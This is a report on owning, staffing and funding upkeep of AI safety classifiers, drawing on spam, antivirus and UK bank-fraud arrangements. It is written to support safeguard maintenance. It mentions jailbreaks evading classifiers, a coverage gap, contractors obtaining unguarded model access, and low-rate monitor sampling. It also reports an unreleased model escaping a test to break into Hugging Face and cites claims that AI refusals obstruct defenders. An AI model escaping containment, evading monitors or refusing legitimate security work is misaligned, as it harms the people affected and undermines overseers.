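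Anthropic's repair of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, is a useful precedent. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces some faults to messy code that had accumulated. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and asked the owner of each to test and fix it. Its checks found problems in more than 10% of them, and each had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. A company could do the same with its classifiers once a year, and switch off any exemption that nobody defends.

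This evidence shows how ownership fails, but not how often. Sculley and colleagues described problems they had seen without counting them, and the accounts of Anthropic's coverage gap don't identify who was responsible for the classifiers or the flag. The classifiers may well have had a capable owner whose job was to keep them accurate on public products. An owner would have prevented the gap only if the job included finding traffic the classifiers didn't score and the power to refuse exemptions.

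After Claude models reached the internet from a contractor's cybersecurity test environments, US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic to ask "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing" the network logs. A company should be able to answer the same question about every classifier without an investigation.

### The people the work needs

An owner coordinates work that takes several kinds of skill. The table lists the main roles and, for each one, a symptom that suggests it is vacant.

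| Role | Regular work | A sign that nobody is doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Settle borderline cases and keep the written rules current | Reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of request |
| Threat intelligence | Investigate real attackers and describe their methods | Every attack in the test set came from the company's own staff |
| Labelling | Label recent traffic and check that reviewers agree | The newest labelled misses are months old |
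| Engineering | Retrain, test and release the classifier, and connect it to each product | Nobody can list the products it runs on |
| On-call response | Act on alarms at any hour, including by rolling back an update | Friday night's alarms wait until Monday |

Anthropic's 2025 description of its Safeguards team lists a similar mix of specialists, in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The update to Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks and involved most of these kinds of specialists, as well as experts from outside the company. It would probably have taken longer if any of those people had been unavailable.

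Threat intelligence can easily become disconnected from classifier work, because investigators may consider a case finished once the account is closed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives code names to groups that abuse the company's models and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of their operations. A classifier team needs more specific information, such as the prompts that got through, the variations the group tried and the score each one received. The investigator should hand this over before closing the case, and the classifier's owner should record whether the current version catches those prompts and variations.

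A small company can give one person several roles, but the person who retrains a classifier shouldn't be the only one who approves its release. Someone who has spent weeks on a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad test result. Someone else should also control the test set, or examples from it will eventually end up in the training data.

On-call response needs more people than one classifier can justify. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones et al., 2016) recommends that engineers spend no more than a quarter of their time on call. If two people are always on duty in week-long shifts, a team at a single site needs at least eight. Most companies will therefore have one rota for all their classifiers, and the engineer who gets an alarm will often never have worked on the classifier concerned. That person needs written instructions covering how to roll it back, what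 the product does while it is down, and whom to call.

Someone also has to decide who may dismiss an alarm. When automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left the environments in use longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. The risk is greater for classifiers that detect rare harms, because a reviewer who has just seen a hundred false alarms will expect the next flag to be false too. A second person could review a small random sample of dismissed flags each week to estimate how often correct ones are dismissed.

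### What staffing figures show

AI companies publish little about how many people maintain their classifiers, but they do publish some workload figures. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans between July and December 2025, and overturned about 1,700 bans. If each appeal took ten minutes to review, the work would take nearly 8,700 hours, or more than eight people working full-time for those six months. That estimate covers only appeals, and it assumes that people read them all. The overturned bans, about 3% of the number of appeals, are a poor measure of the classifiers' false alarm rate, because many users never appeal and a ban can rest on other evidence.

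Social networks have to disclose more, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many people moderate their content, by language. Reuters compared the first reports in November 2023 and found 16,974 moderators for YouTube, 6,125 for TikTok and 2,294 for X, formerly Twitter. By the following spring, X had cut its moderators by almost 20% and the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to 7, according to the European Commission.

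Those figures count moderators, most of whom don't maintain classifiers. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained a more useful breakdown from X and published it in January 2024. Between October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company, and May 2023, its trust and safety staff fell 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of trust and safety engineers fell 80%, from 279 to 55. Anyone who saw only the total would have greatly underestimated the loss of people who could repair an automated system.

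In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred moderation and safety jobs in Britain at risk as it moved more of the work to AI. The company said that automated systems identified more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That percentage leaves out violations that neither the systems nor the moderators found. It would also rise if TikTok stopped looking for violations by hand, so readers can't tell from it whether the remaining staff are enough.

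In 2026, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Temporary staff can clear a backlog, but the tools they build will still need upkeep after they leave. Each tool therefore needs a permanent owner before then, or a new maintenance backlog will build up.

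Headcount doesn't show whether a particular classifier has an owner, how quickly the team repairs it or whether it runs on all the intended traffic. Doubling the number of reviewers would not have exposed Anthropic's coverage gap, because the platforms sent them no flags to review. A falling headcount doesn't prove that protection has worsened either, because better tools can let fewer people do more. Judging a staffing cut requires the miss rate, false alarm rate and typical repair time from before and after it.

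### Reviewers' pay and health

Outside companies do much of the labelling, and clients can pay them far more than the reviewers earn. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (*Time*, 2023) that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour to label text for one of its early safety classifiers. The reviewers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the fee, depending on seniority and performance. Sama said the fee also covered its other costs. A company that wants reviewers to earn a decent wage therefore has to write the wage into the contract.

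Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail, and reviewers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them. Sama said it offered counselling, but the employees said the sessions were rare and didn't help. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, so OpenAI also lost a trained labelling team.

Reviewers of images and video have reported similar injuries. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. That is about $4,700 for each of the roughly 11,000 people covered, before legal fees. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. The diagnoses show that the harm can be severe and can affect many people on the same contract, but not how common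 the disorder is among moderators in general, because those diagnosed were suing the company.

Better classifiers can make reviewers' jobs harder, because a larger share of the conversations they read is harmful. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged conversation reads 20 an hour. If fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, the reviewer sees about one harmful conversation per working day. If an AI model first removes most of the false alarms, so that half of the remaining flags are correct, the company needs far fewer reviewers, but each one sees ten harmful conversations an hour. Limits on exposure should therefore cover the number of harmful conversations a reviewer reads as well as the hours worked.

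Companies can also blur images until a reviewer chooses to see them, let reviewers refuse certain categories, and provide counselling during paid time. These measures need to cover vendors' staff as well, and a quota that penalises breaks will defeat them. They also have a practical purpose, because exhausted reviewers make more mistakes, and experienced reviewers who leave take their knowledge of borderline cases with them.

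Outsourcing also creates a security problem. Most of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms were not classifier reviewers, but Anthropic had likewise left their hiring and vetting to outside employers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. A classifier's owner should know which vendors' staff can use a model without the classifier, and who vetted them.

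### What companies must do after launch

It can be hard to establish what a company has promised. ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, attributes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a promise that "the classifiers will be regularly updated". The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. But the quoted words come from an October 2024 entry on the web page that accompanies the policy, where Anthropic (2026) describes its plans as "non-binding". ConductAtlas had not checked the clause against the latest version of that page.

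In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but it doesn't commit to updating them regularly. The promise could mean only that a new classifier must do as well as the original did against the attacks of early 2025, or it could mean that the new one must do as well against today's attacks, which would require continual updates. Anthropic adds that it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic says that it regularly updates its classifiers according to how people use its models, but it doesn't say how often.

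The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) criticised an earlier version of the policy for setting broad outcomes without measurable procedures. The same criticism applies to the promise of robustness, which specifies no test, error rate or deadline. A policy could require a company to test its classifier regularly and publish the results, but leave the timing of updates to engineers, since a fixed monthly update could force the company to release a worse classifier on schedule.

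The policy is firmer on reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and either keep its safeguards as described or report noteworthy deviations. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. These rules help explain why the public knows about the coverage gap, but a company can't report a deviation it hasn't found, as the February report showed.

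The gap is hard to reconcile with the policy in force when it began. Since 2024, Anthropic had allowed itself to replace its usual safeguards with access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users". But neither substitute was working properly, because many of the contractors had passed only weak checks and the flag had turned off the monitoring.

In the EU, the main guidance is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It applies to the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as a voluntary way to comply with some duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to safety measures throughout a model's life. The site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering and continuous monitoring among these measures. Signatories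 also agree to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly holds companies to their own plans. The statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains that they must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. They must also describe how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate before they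 release a model or use it extensively internally. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, among other threats. A promise about classifiers is therefore easier to enforce in California if it appears in that framework than if it appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The last months of the coverage gap fell after SB 53 took effect. Whether the gap broke the law during that time would depend on the framework's wording, including how it treats contractors. SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but its definition centres on actual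 harm and on models that deceive their developers, so a disabled classifier that led to no known harm probably wouldn't qualify.

Both the EU code and SB 53 require a company to consider responsibility and adequacy across the whole organisation, so each company decides who looks after each classifier. Neither sets a maximum miss rate or specifies how often a company must retrain.

### An ownership record for one classifier

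One page per classifier is enough, as long as people keep it current. This invented example is for a biological-weapons classifier at a service with 10 million conversations a day.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer, who can stop a release |
| Deputy | A second named engineer, who has carried out at least one update |
| Traffic covered | Consumer app, business customers, cloud partners and contractor platforms: all conversations |
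| Exemptions | 40 red-teaming accounts: blocking off, logging on, expires 31 January 2027 |
| Other systems that use its scores | Account enforcement and the reviewers' priority queue |
| Last test | 20 November 2026: 5% of harmful prompts missed, 0.1% false alarms |
| Next test | 18 December 2026, or earlier if the model, product or policy changes |
| Daily check | Share of conversations scored on each platform, plus planted test items |

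The owner should be a named person, because a team can still be listed as the owner after everyone who understood the classifier has left. When the owner resigns or changes jobs, the company should transfer the classifier to someone else before the owner's last day in the role. The owner's deputy needs recent practice at the work, because someone who has only read the instructions may find during an emergency that a password has expired or a step is missing.

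Coverage should be stated as a percentage for each kind of traffic, because simply saying that traffic is monitored can mislead. According to rud.is, when Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, it checks everything from some common coding tools but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic, and the cyber incidents that led it to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor would have only about a 2% chance of sampling even one of ten separate harmful events.

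Every exemption needs an expiry date and approval from someone outside the team that asked for it. Blocking and logging should have separate switches, because red-teamers often need blocking turned off so the model will answer, but there is rarely a good reason to stop recording what the classifier would have done.

The daily check has three steps:

1. Count the conversations on each platform from billing or computing records. The classifier's own logs won't do, because a platform it has never scored doesn't appear in them.
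2. Divide the number of conversations the classifier scored by that count, and raise an alarm if the share on any platform is below 99.9%. An average across platforms can hide a gap. If a contractor platform with 400,000 of the 10 million daily conversations had no classifier at all, the overall share would still be 96%.
3. Send a few planted items through each platform, and confirm that the classifier blocks them and that the flags reach the reviewers' queue. These should be items it always catches, because the purpose is to find a broken connection and not to measure decay.

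Alarms go to the engineer on call as well as to the owner, who may be asleep or on holiday. If no result arrives by a set time each morning, the engineer should treat the check as failed, because the fault that stops a classifier can also stop the program that monitors it.

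## Deciding who pays: what spam, fraud and antivirus arrangements show

A classifier's owner needs money for labels, tests and on-call shifts, and the AI company that provides the money often isn't the one that suffers when it runs out. Suppose a year of upkeep costs C and prevents harm worth H. For every dollar of harm, a share s comes back to the company as refunds, damages, fines or lost business. Upkeep is worthwhile for society as a whole if H > C, but it saves the company money only if

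sH > C.

If upkeep costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, the company saves money only when s, the share of that harm it would have borne, is above 20%. People have had decades to settle who pays for spam filtering, antivirus software and payment fraud, and s differs widely among the three.

| Arrangement | Who pays for upkeep | Who suffers if it lapses | Same party? |
|---|---|---|---|
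| Spam filter run by an email provider | The provider | Its users | No, but users notice and can leave |
| Shared list of spam sources | Large commercial users, or a single owner | Mail systems that use the list, and senders it wrongly blocks | Partly |
| Volunteer spam rules | Volunteers, with their time | Mail systems that use the rules | Partly |
| Antivirus subscription | The customer | The customer, then anyone the infected computer attacks | Mostly |
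| Card payments | Banks and merchants | Whichever of them the card rules make liable | Mostly |
| UK bank transfers since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks | Both banks, and victims for about a third of losses | Mostly |
| AI safety classifier | The AI company | Mainly third parties | Rarely |

### Spam, where users see the misses

Spam costs other people far more than it earns. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that it costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher because the cost figure covers only the United States. They add that spam would cost much more if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

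Email providers pay for their own filters, although spam harms their users first. They have good reason to, because users see the spam that gets through. Users can report it with one click, which gives the provider a free label, or they can move to a rival. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist's reply to Rao and Reiley, argues that large providers even gain from spam, since good filters attract users. An AI company gets no such help with misuse, because someone who has talked a chatbot into writing malware won't report the failure or want to leave.

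Many mail systems also check a shared blocklist of internet addresses that send spam before they accept a message. One organisation can maintain the list for thousands of others, provided enough of them contribute. Spamhaus lets low-volume, non-commercial users check its public lists for free, but requires internet providers and companies that sell spam filters to subscribe. According to Spamhaus Technology, new entries reach its oldest free lists in 1 to 15 minutes, while users of its newer services, free or paid, get them in real time. SpamRats, which runs a smaller list, offers it free to mail systems with fewer than about 5,000 mailboxes and asks large providers and filter sellers to help pay for gathering the data, according to its *Subscription Service*.

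A spam blocklist that depends on one owner can disappear. SORBS was under constant attack from spammers and sometimes blocked harmless addresses, as heise online's *Blocked out* recounts. It changed hands several times before its last owner, the security company Proofpoint, switched it off on 5 June 2024. Proofpoint cited sustainability and declined to recommend a replacement, so administrators who used SORBS had to find their own.

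Some abandoned lists have done more damage than that. ORDB, an early blocklist, closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept checking it. In March 2008 it started listing every address on the internet, and those servers rejected legitimate mail until somebody removed ORDB from their settings.

Volunteers maintain the rules for SpamAssassin, a free filter that gives a message points for suspicious features and by default treats it as spam at five points. One rule penalised messages dated far in the future, which its author had defined as 2010 or later. On 1 January 2010 the rule began adding up to 3.5 points to every new message. A developer had already made the easy correction in the development version, but nobody had sent it to existing users. The volunteers did so that day. Distributing corrections is dull work that unpaid people are especially likely to put off.

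### Antivirus, where the customer pays for updates

Antivirus companies sell ongoing updates along with the program. A customer who stops paying generally stops getting them, and the customer's own computer becomes easier to infect. Customers can't easily tell how much malware a product misses, but independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives regularly test the main products and publish the results, so a vendor that neglects its detector risks losing renewals. But the person who pays isn't always the one harmed, because an infected computer may send spam or attack strangers' machines without its owner noticing.

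In June 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software on national security grounds. It let the company keep sending updates to existing American customers until 29 September to give them time to switch products. An AI company that discontinues a classifier its customers rely on should give them at least as much warning.

Antivirus vendors compete for customers but share much of the data they use to detect malware. VirusTotal, the scanning service that malware researchers use for labels, passes uploaded files and verdicts to security companies. Some companies relied on their rivals' verdicts without contributing their own detector. In 2016 VirusTotal changed its terms to require any company receiving the verdicts to add its scanner to the public service. A shared collection needs a rule like this, since otherwise companies spend least by taking samples and contributing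 nothing.

### Payment fraud, where rules assign the loss

A card payment leaves a record of the amount, the buyer's bank and the merchant, so card rules can assign the loss from every fraudulent payment to somebody. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Generally, the issuing bank bears the rest if the fraud happened in a shop, and the merchant bears it if the fraud happened online, unless the bank had verified the buyer. In October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip readers liable for many losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a reason to buy the readers.

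Britain has recently tried something similar with scams that trick people into making a bank transfer, as described in Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. Under an earlier voluntary code, member banks repaid 68% of what their customers lost in 2023. Firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to repay eligible losses up to £85,000, normally within five business days. The bank that received the money covers half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, except some vulnerable ones.

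In the first year, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%, but the total they repaid hardly changed because there was less fraud. Their other costs rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detection and prevention.

These figures allow a rough test of the condition sH > C. At a repayment rate of 65%, £73 million less fraud saves firms about £47 million a year, slightly more than they spent on extra prevention. At 17%, the same reduction would have saved them about £12 million, and firms would have lost money on the extra prevention. The calculation assumes that the extra prevention caused the whole fall, which Frontier Economics could not establish because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group.

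The best evidence that the rule worked is that firms with more to lose made bigger changes. Before the rule, banks that received scam payments generally repaid nothing. Afterwards, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, because firms that have an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next. Interviews also suggest that the rule had more effect on firms with more to lose. One firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls, after its chief executive led a review of the losses it might face. Firms that already repaid most victims were more likely to say that the rule had sped up existing plans.

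The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the reimbursement rule, but Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule, concluded only that it was a key driver and had caused at least part of the fall.

Fraudsters may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Reported losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The main estimate of the policy's net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year. That falls to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million if the rule caused the whole rise in losses on transfers abroad, and if scams that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as the others. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was probably worthwhile, because fraud might have grown without it.

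The evaluation found no evidence that customers became careless once they could get their money back, though some people had expected this. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so the effect could still appear as more people hear of it. Over the first 18 months, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the cases covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

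Publishing results had much less effect than making firms pay. Since October 2023 the regulator had released figures comparing how the largest banks handled these scams. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few said they had invested as a result, and there was no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

The rule also leaves out companies that could prevent scams earlier. About 69% of these scams, accounting for 30% of losses, start on online platforms, which don't have to contribute. The regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do more. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on changes to the policy for December 2026.

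### What customers pay when an AI classifier is wrong

Customers help pay for an AI company's classifiers through its prices. They also bear the disruption when a false alarm interrupts legitimate work, though this doesn't appear on any invoice. Security teams are especially exposed to false alarms because analysing an attack can look much like planning one.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that defenders lose time when models refuse their requests, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions. The switch delayed the response, though few organisations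 could have made it so quickly. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

This is one vendor's view, and Bianco gives no figures for how often refusals happen or how much time they waste. He also doesn't separate refusals by a classifier from refusals by the model itself, though the two need different fixes. His advice to count refusals is still useful to both sides, because a customer that recorded each refusal and the time lost could show the AI company which false alarms wasted the most time.

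Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier at the service with 10 million conversations a day has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It then wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If each false alarm blocks a user, who loses ten minutes of work worth $50 an hour, users lose about $83,000 a day, or $30 million a year. Suppose also that one blocked user in 100 cancels a $20 monthly subscription that would otherwise have lasted another year. The company then loses almost $9 million in revenue for each year of false alarms, so s is about 0.3 for these errors.

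For misses, s is often close to zero, so a company that considers only its own revenue will spend upkeep money on reducing false alarms first, and may accept more misses to do so. Whoever approves a looser threshold should therefore have to see an estimate of the extra misses next to the expected gain in sales.

### Why the cost of a miss rarely comes back

When a bank misses a scam, the victim is often its own customer and has a reason to complain. The payment record identifies the amount, the date and both banks. By contrast, the victim of a hack may never learn that the attacker used a chatbot. Even if the police find out, the company that runs the chatbot can argue that the attacker had other tools or would have succeeded without help. The victim usually has no contract with that company. And much of the harm, such as the abuse of a child or a delayed operation at a hacked hospital, has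 no obvious price.

An AI company is in much the same position as the receiving bank before October 2024, because the person it fails to stop is its own customer and the victim is usually someone else's. Receiving banks improved their controls once they had to pay half of the victim's reimbursement, which suggests that AI companies might do the same if they bore more of the cost. But responsibility would be harder to assign to an AI company, because a bank transfer can always be traced to a receiving account, while a stolen password doesn't show which chatbot helped steal it.

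Reputation is one other pressure on AI companies, since a well-publicised attack could drive away customers and make it harder to hire. This pressure is strongest for harms that people can see and trace to one product. The weak response to Britain's bank rankings suggests that customers take little notice of ordinary differences in safety, even when their own money is at risk. Most victims of AI misuse are not customers, and no comparable ranking of classifier misses exists. A disaster might also damage trust in the whole industry, so the company responsible would bear only part of the loss.

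Lawsuits are more direct. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The family knew which product to sue over because the conversations were on his phone. Most victims of AI-assisted fraud or hacking have no such record of which product was used. The case might also lead companies to keep fewer records of flags that nobody acted on, because those records can become evidence against them.

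Regulation can require upkeep before anyone is hurt. The EU and California already make large developers plan for serious risks, but they penalize a company only for breaking a rule or its own framework. A company that follows a weak plan can therefore allow a great deal of harm without being penalized.

Insurance could turn a rare future loss into a yearly premium. An insurer might charge less to a company that re-tests its classifiers every month, as some already do for businesses that secure their staff's logins. But AI companies have little to insure against until courts or laws make them liable, and insurers have few past losses to base prices on. Insurers also worry that one new jailbreak could cause losses for many clients at once. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

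### Classifiers that their users don't maintain

Many businesses use a classifier that somebody else built and gives away. The best-known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores comments for toxicity and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including requests from *The New York Times* and other publishers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after 31 December 2026 and that the company won't help users migrate. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen and that it wants to work on other problems. The publishers and researchers who depend on the service will have to pay for the move themselves.

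Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied the service and found that even its upkeep had caused problems. Jigsaw retrained the model as slurs and coded language changed, as any toxicity classifier requires. But users couldn't stay on a fixed version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update. When researchers rescored a popular collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by almost half. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark.

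An unannounced update can also make a business's threshold wrong, and the business will find out only if it tests the service itself. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's free moderation service has a similar weakness, because the model can change while its name, which always refers to the latest version, stays the same. Anyone using such a service should send it the same labelled test set every week and investigate when the scores change.

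Open-weight guard models, which anyone can download and run, have the opposite problem. The developer can't withdraw or silently change a copy that a business has downloaded, but that copy also never improves by itself. Meta released the first four numbered versions of Llama Guard in December 2023, April 2024, July 2024 and April 2025. A user who installed each one immediately would have waited four, three and then nine months for updates. The frozen jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested got clearly worse within nine months, although the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Attackers can also download an open model and test prompts on their own computers until one passes, without anyone noticing.

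Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy with each prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this shifts responsibility for defining harm to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models. A new policy also can't teach the model to recognise a disguise it has never encountered.

Neither Meta nor Jigsaw promised free users a level of accuracy, and neither pays when a user's copy misses something. A business that adopts a free classifier therefore avoids the cost of building one but has to pay to keep it accurate. The business needs its own labelled examples, a named owner for the classifier, and a tested replacement in case the classifier is discontinued.

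### Five ways to fund upkeep for AI

Companies usually pay for classifier upkeep from their own budgets, and for daily work this arrangement is hard to improve on. The company can see its own traffic, knows about coming product changes and can repair a classifier within days. Outsiders can't do that without access to conversations that customers expect to stay private. But managers can cut the budget without any immediate effect on revenue, and the harm appears later and elsewhere. X's cuts to its safety engineers showed how quickly such cuts can happen. A multi-year funding commitment that managers could reduce only with the board's approval would give some protection.

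An AI company could add a small fee to each conversation and reserve the money for safeguards. If upkeep cost $10 million a year, a service with 10 million daily conversations would need about 0.27 cents from each. The fund would grow with traffic, and business customers who could see the fee might ask what it bought. But much of the work costs the same however many people use the product. A company with the same upkeep costs but only 100,000 conversations a day would have to charge about 27 cents for each, and its customers would go elsewhere. Price-sensitive customers might also choose a rival that skips both the fee and the upkeep.

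Companies could jointly pay for a **shared industry pool** of attacks, expert labels and test sets, which would help small firms most. When one company finds a new jailbreak, the others could add it to their training data before attackers try it on them. Part of the structure exists, since the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Hartmann and colleagues suggest the non-profit MLCommons as a model for running shared tools. MLCommons took over Dynabench, a testing platform, from Meta in 2022.

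British banks' experience suggests that AI companies will be slow to share data. The banks told Frontier Economics that pooled fraud data become valuable only once most firms take part, that small firms may pay more than they gain, and that attempts to make sharing compulsory had stalled. AI companies have further reason for caution because the most useful samples may contain private conversations or dangerous biological information. If they all used the same classifier, one successful jailbreak would work against every company. A pool should therefore supply attacks and tests, as VirusTotal does for malware, and leave each company to train its own classifier. It should also require members to contribute, as VirusTotal does.

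**Public funding.** Taxpayers have an interest in preventing the harm, since strangers bear most of it. Governments also know things about weapons that companies can't easily learn, and American and British government testers have already found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Publicly funding a company's routine retraining is harder to defend, because it would subsidise profitable businesses for a cost their own products create.

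Government money isn't always steady either. The CVE programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability a standard number, and security teams worldwide rely on it. In April 2025 its US government contract was within a day of expiring when officials extended it for 11 months. Hartmann and colleagues note that research grants usually end long before the need for maintenance does. Public money would be most useful for independent testing and for expert labels for the rarest, most serious harms, with several funders so that one withdrawal doesn't end the work.

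**Liability.** Of the five, only liability directly raises s for misses, and the British evidence suggests it can change spending quickly. It also leaves companies free to find the cheapest way to prevent harm, whether that is more labels, better account checks or a different product design. A law could make a company pay for any harm its product materially helped to cause, or only if the company had neglected its safeguards. The second approach is fairer when an attacker uses a method nobody could have foreseen. It would also give companies a reason to keep time-ordered test results and repair records, which they would use to defend themselves.

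The objections are serious. Victims would still have to show which AI product an attacker had used. Companies facing large claims might block far more legitimate work, and a single large claim might put a small developer out of business. Misuse could move to open models, whose developers can't monitor what people do with a downloaded copy, much as some British fraud seems to have moved to foreign transfers. Britain limited some of these risks by capping each claim and splitting it equally between two firms, which was possible because every payment had a definite amount and left a record.

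AI liability could begin with harms that leave similar evidence. If someone uses an AI agent to send fraudulent payments or break into a business, the agent's logs may show what it did and when, and the bank or business can calculate the loss. A law would have to require companies to keep those logs for a set period, because otherwise they could make themselves harder to sue by deleting them early.

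## Setting the upkeep budget

Whoever ends up paying, the owner of a classifier has to ask for a specific sum. Eight lines cover most of the work.

| Line | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | New examples for training and testing | More classifiers, more updates |
| Audits | People reading samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | More classifiers, rarer harms |
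| Staff | The owner, deputy, policy and threat specialists, on-call shifts | Mostly fixed, then more classifiers |
| Retraining | Computing for training, tests and silent trials | More updates |
| Running costs | Scoring live conversations | More traffic |
| Red-teaming and bounties | Attacks on each new version, and prizes | More classifiers, more updates |
| Appeals | Rereading decisions that users dispute | More traffic, more false alarms |
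| Reserve | Emergency repairs | More sudden attacks |

Only two of these budget lines rise directly with traffic. Measuring a miss rate to a given precision takes as many harmful examples on a small service as on a large one, so a company with a hundredth of the traffic still needs about as many labels. If people review every flag instead of a sample, review also becomes a cost that rises with traffic, and usually the largest such cost. People may soon be unable to review every flag raised on AI agents' activity. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

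A company can save on labels or on retraining, but saving on both may make its classifier less accurate. Piet and colleagues found that retraining their whole jailbreak detector on its own labels worked well. They also tried a cheaper update, retraining only a small final layer each week. With correct labels for every prompt, this version missed 0.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, about the same as retraining the whole model. With the detector's own labels, it missed 4.4%, which was worse than not updating the detector at all.

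### How often to update

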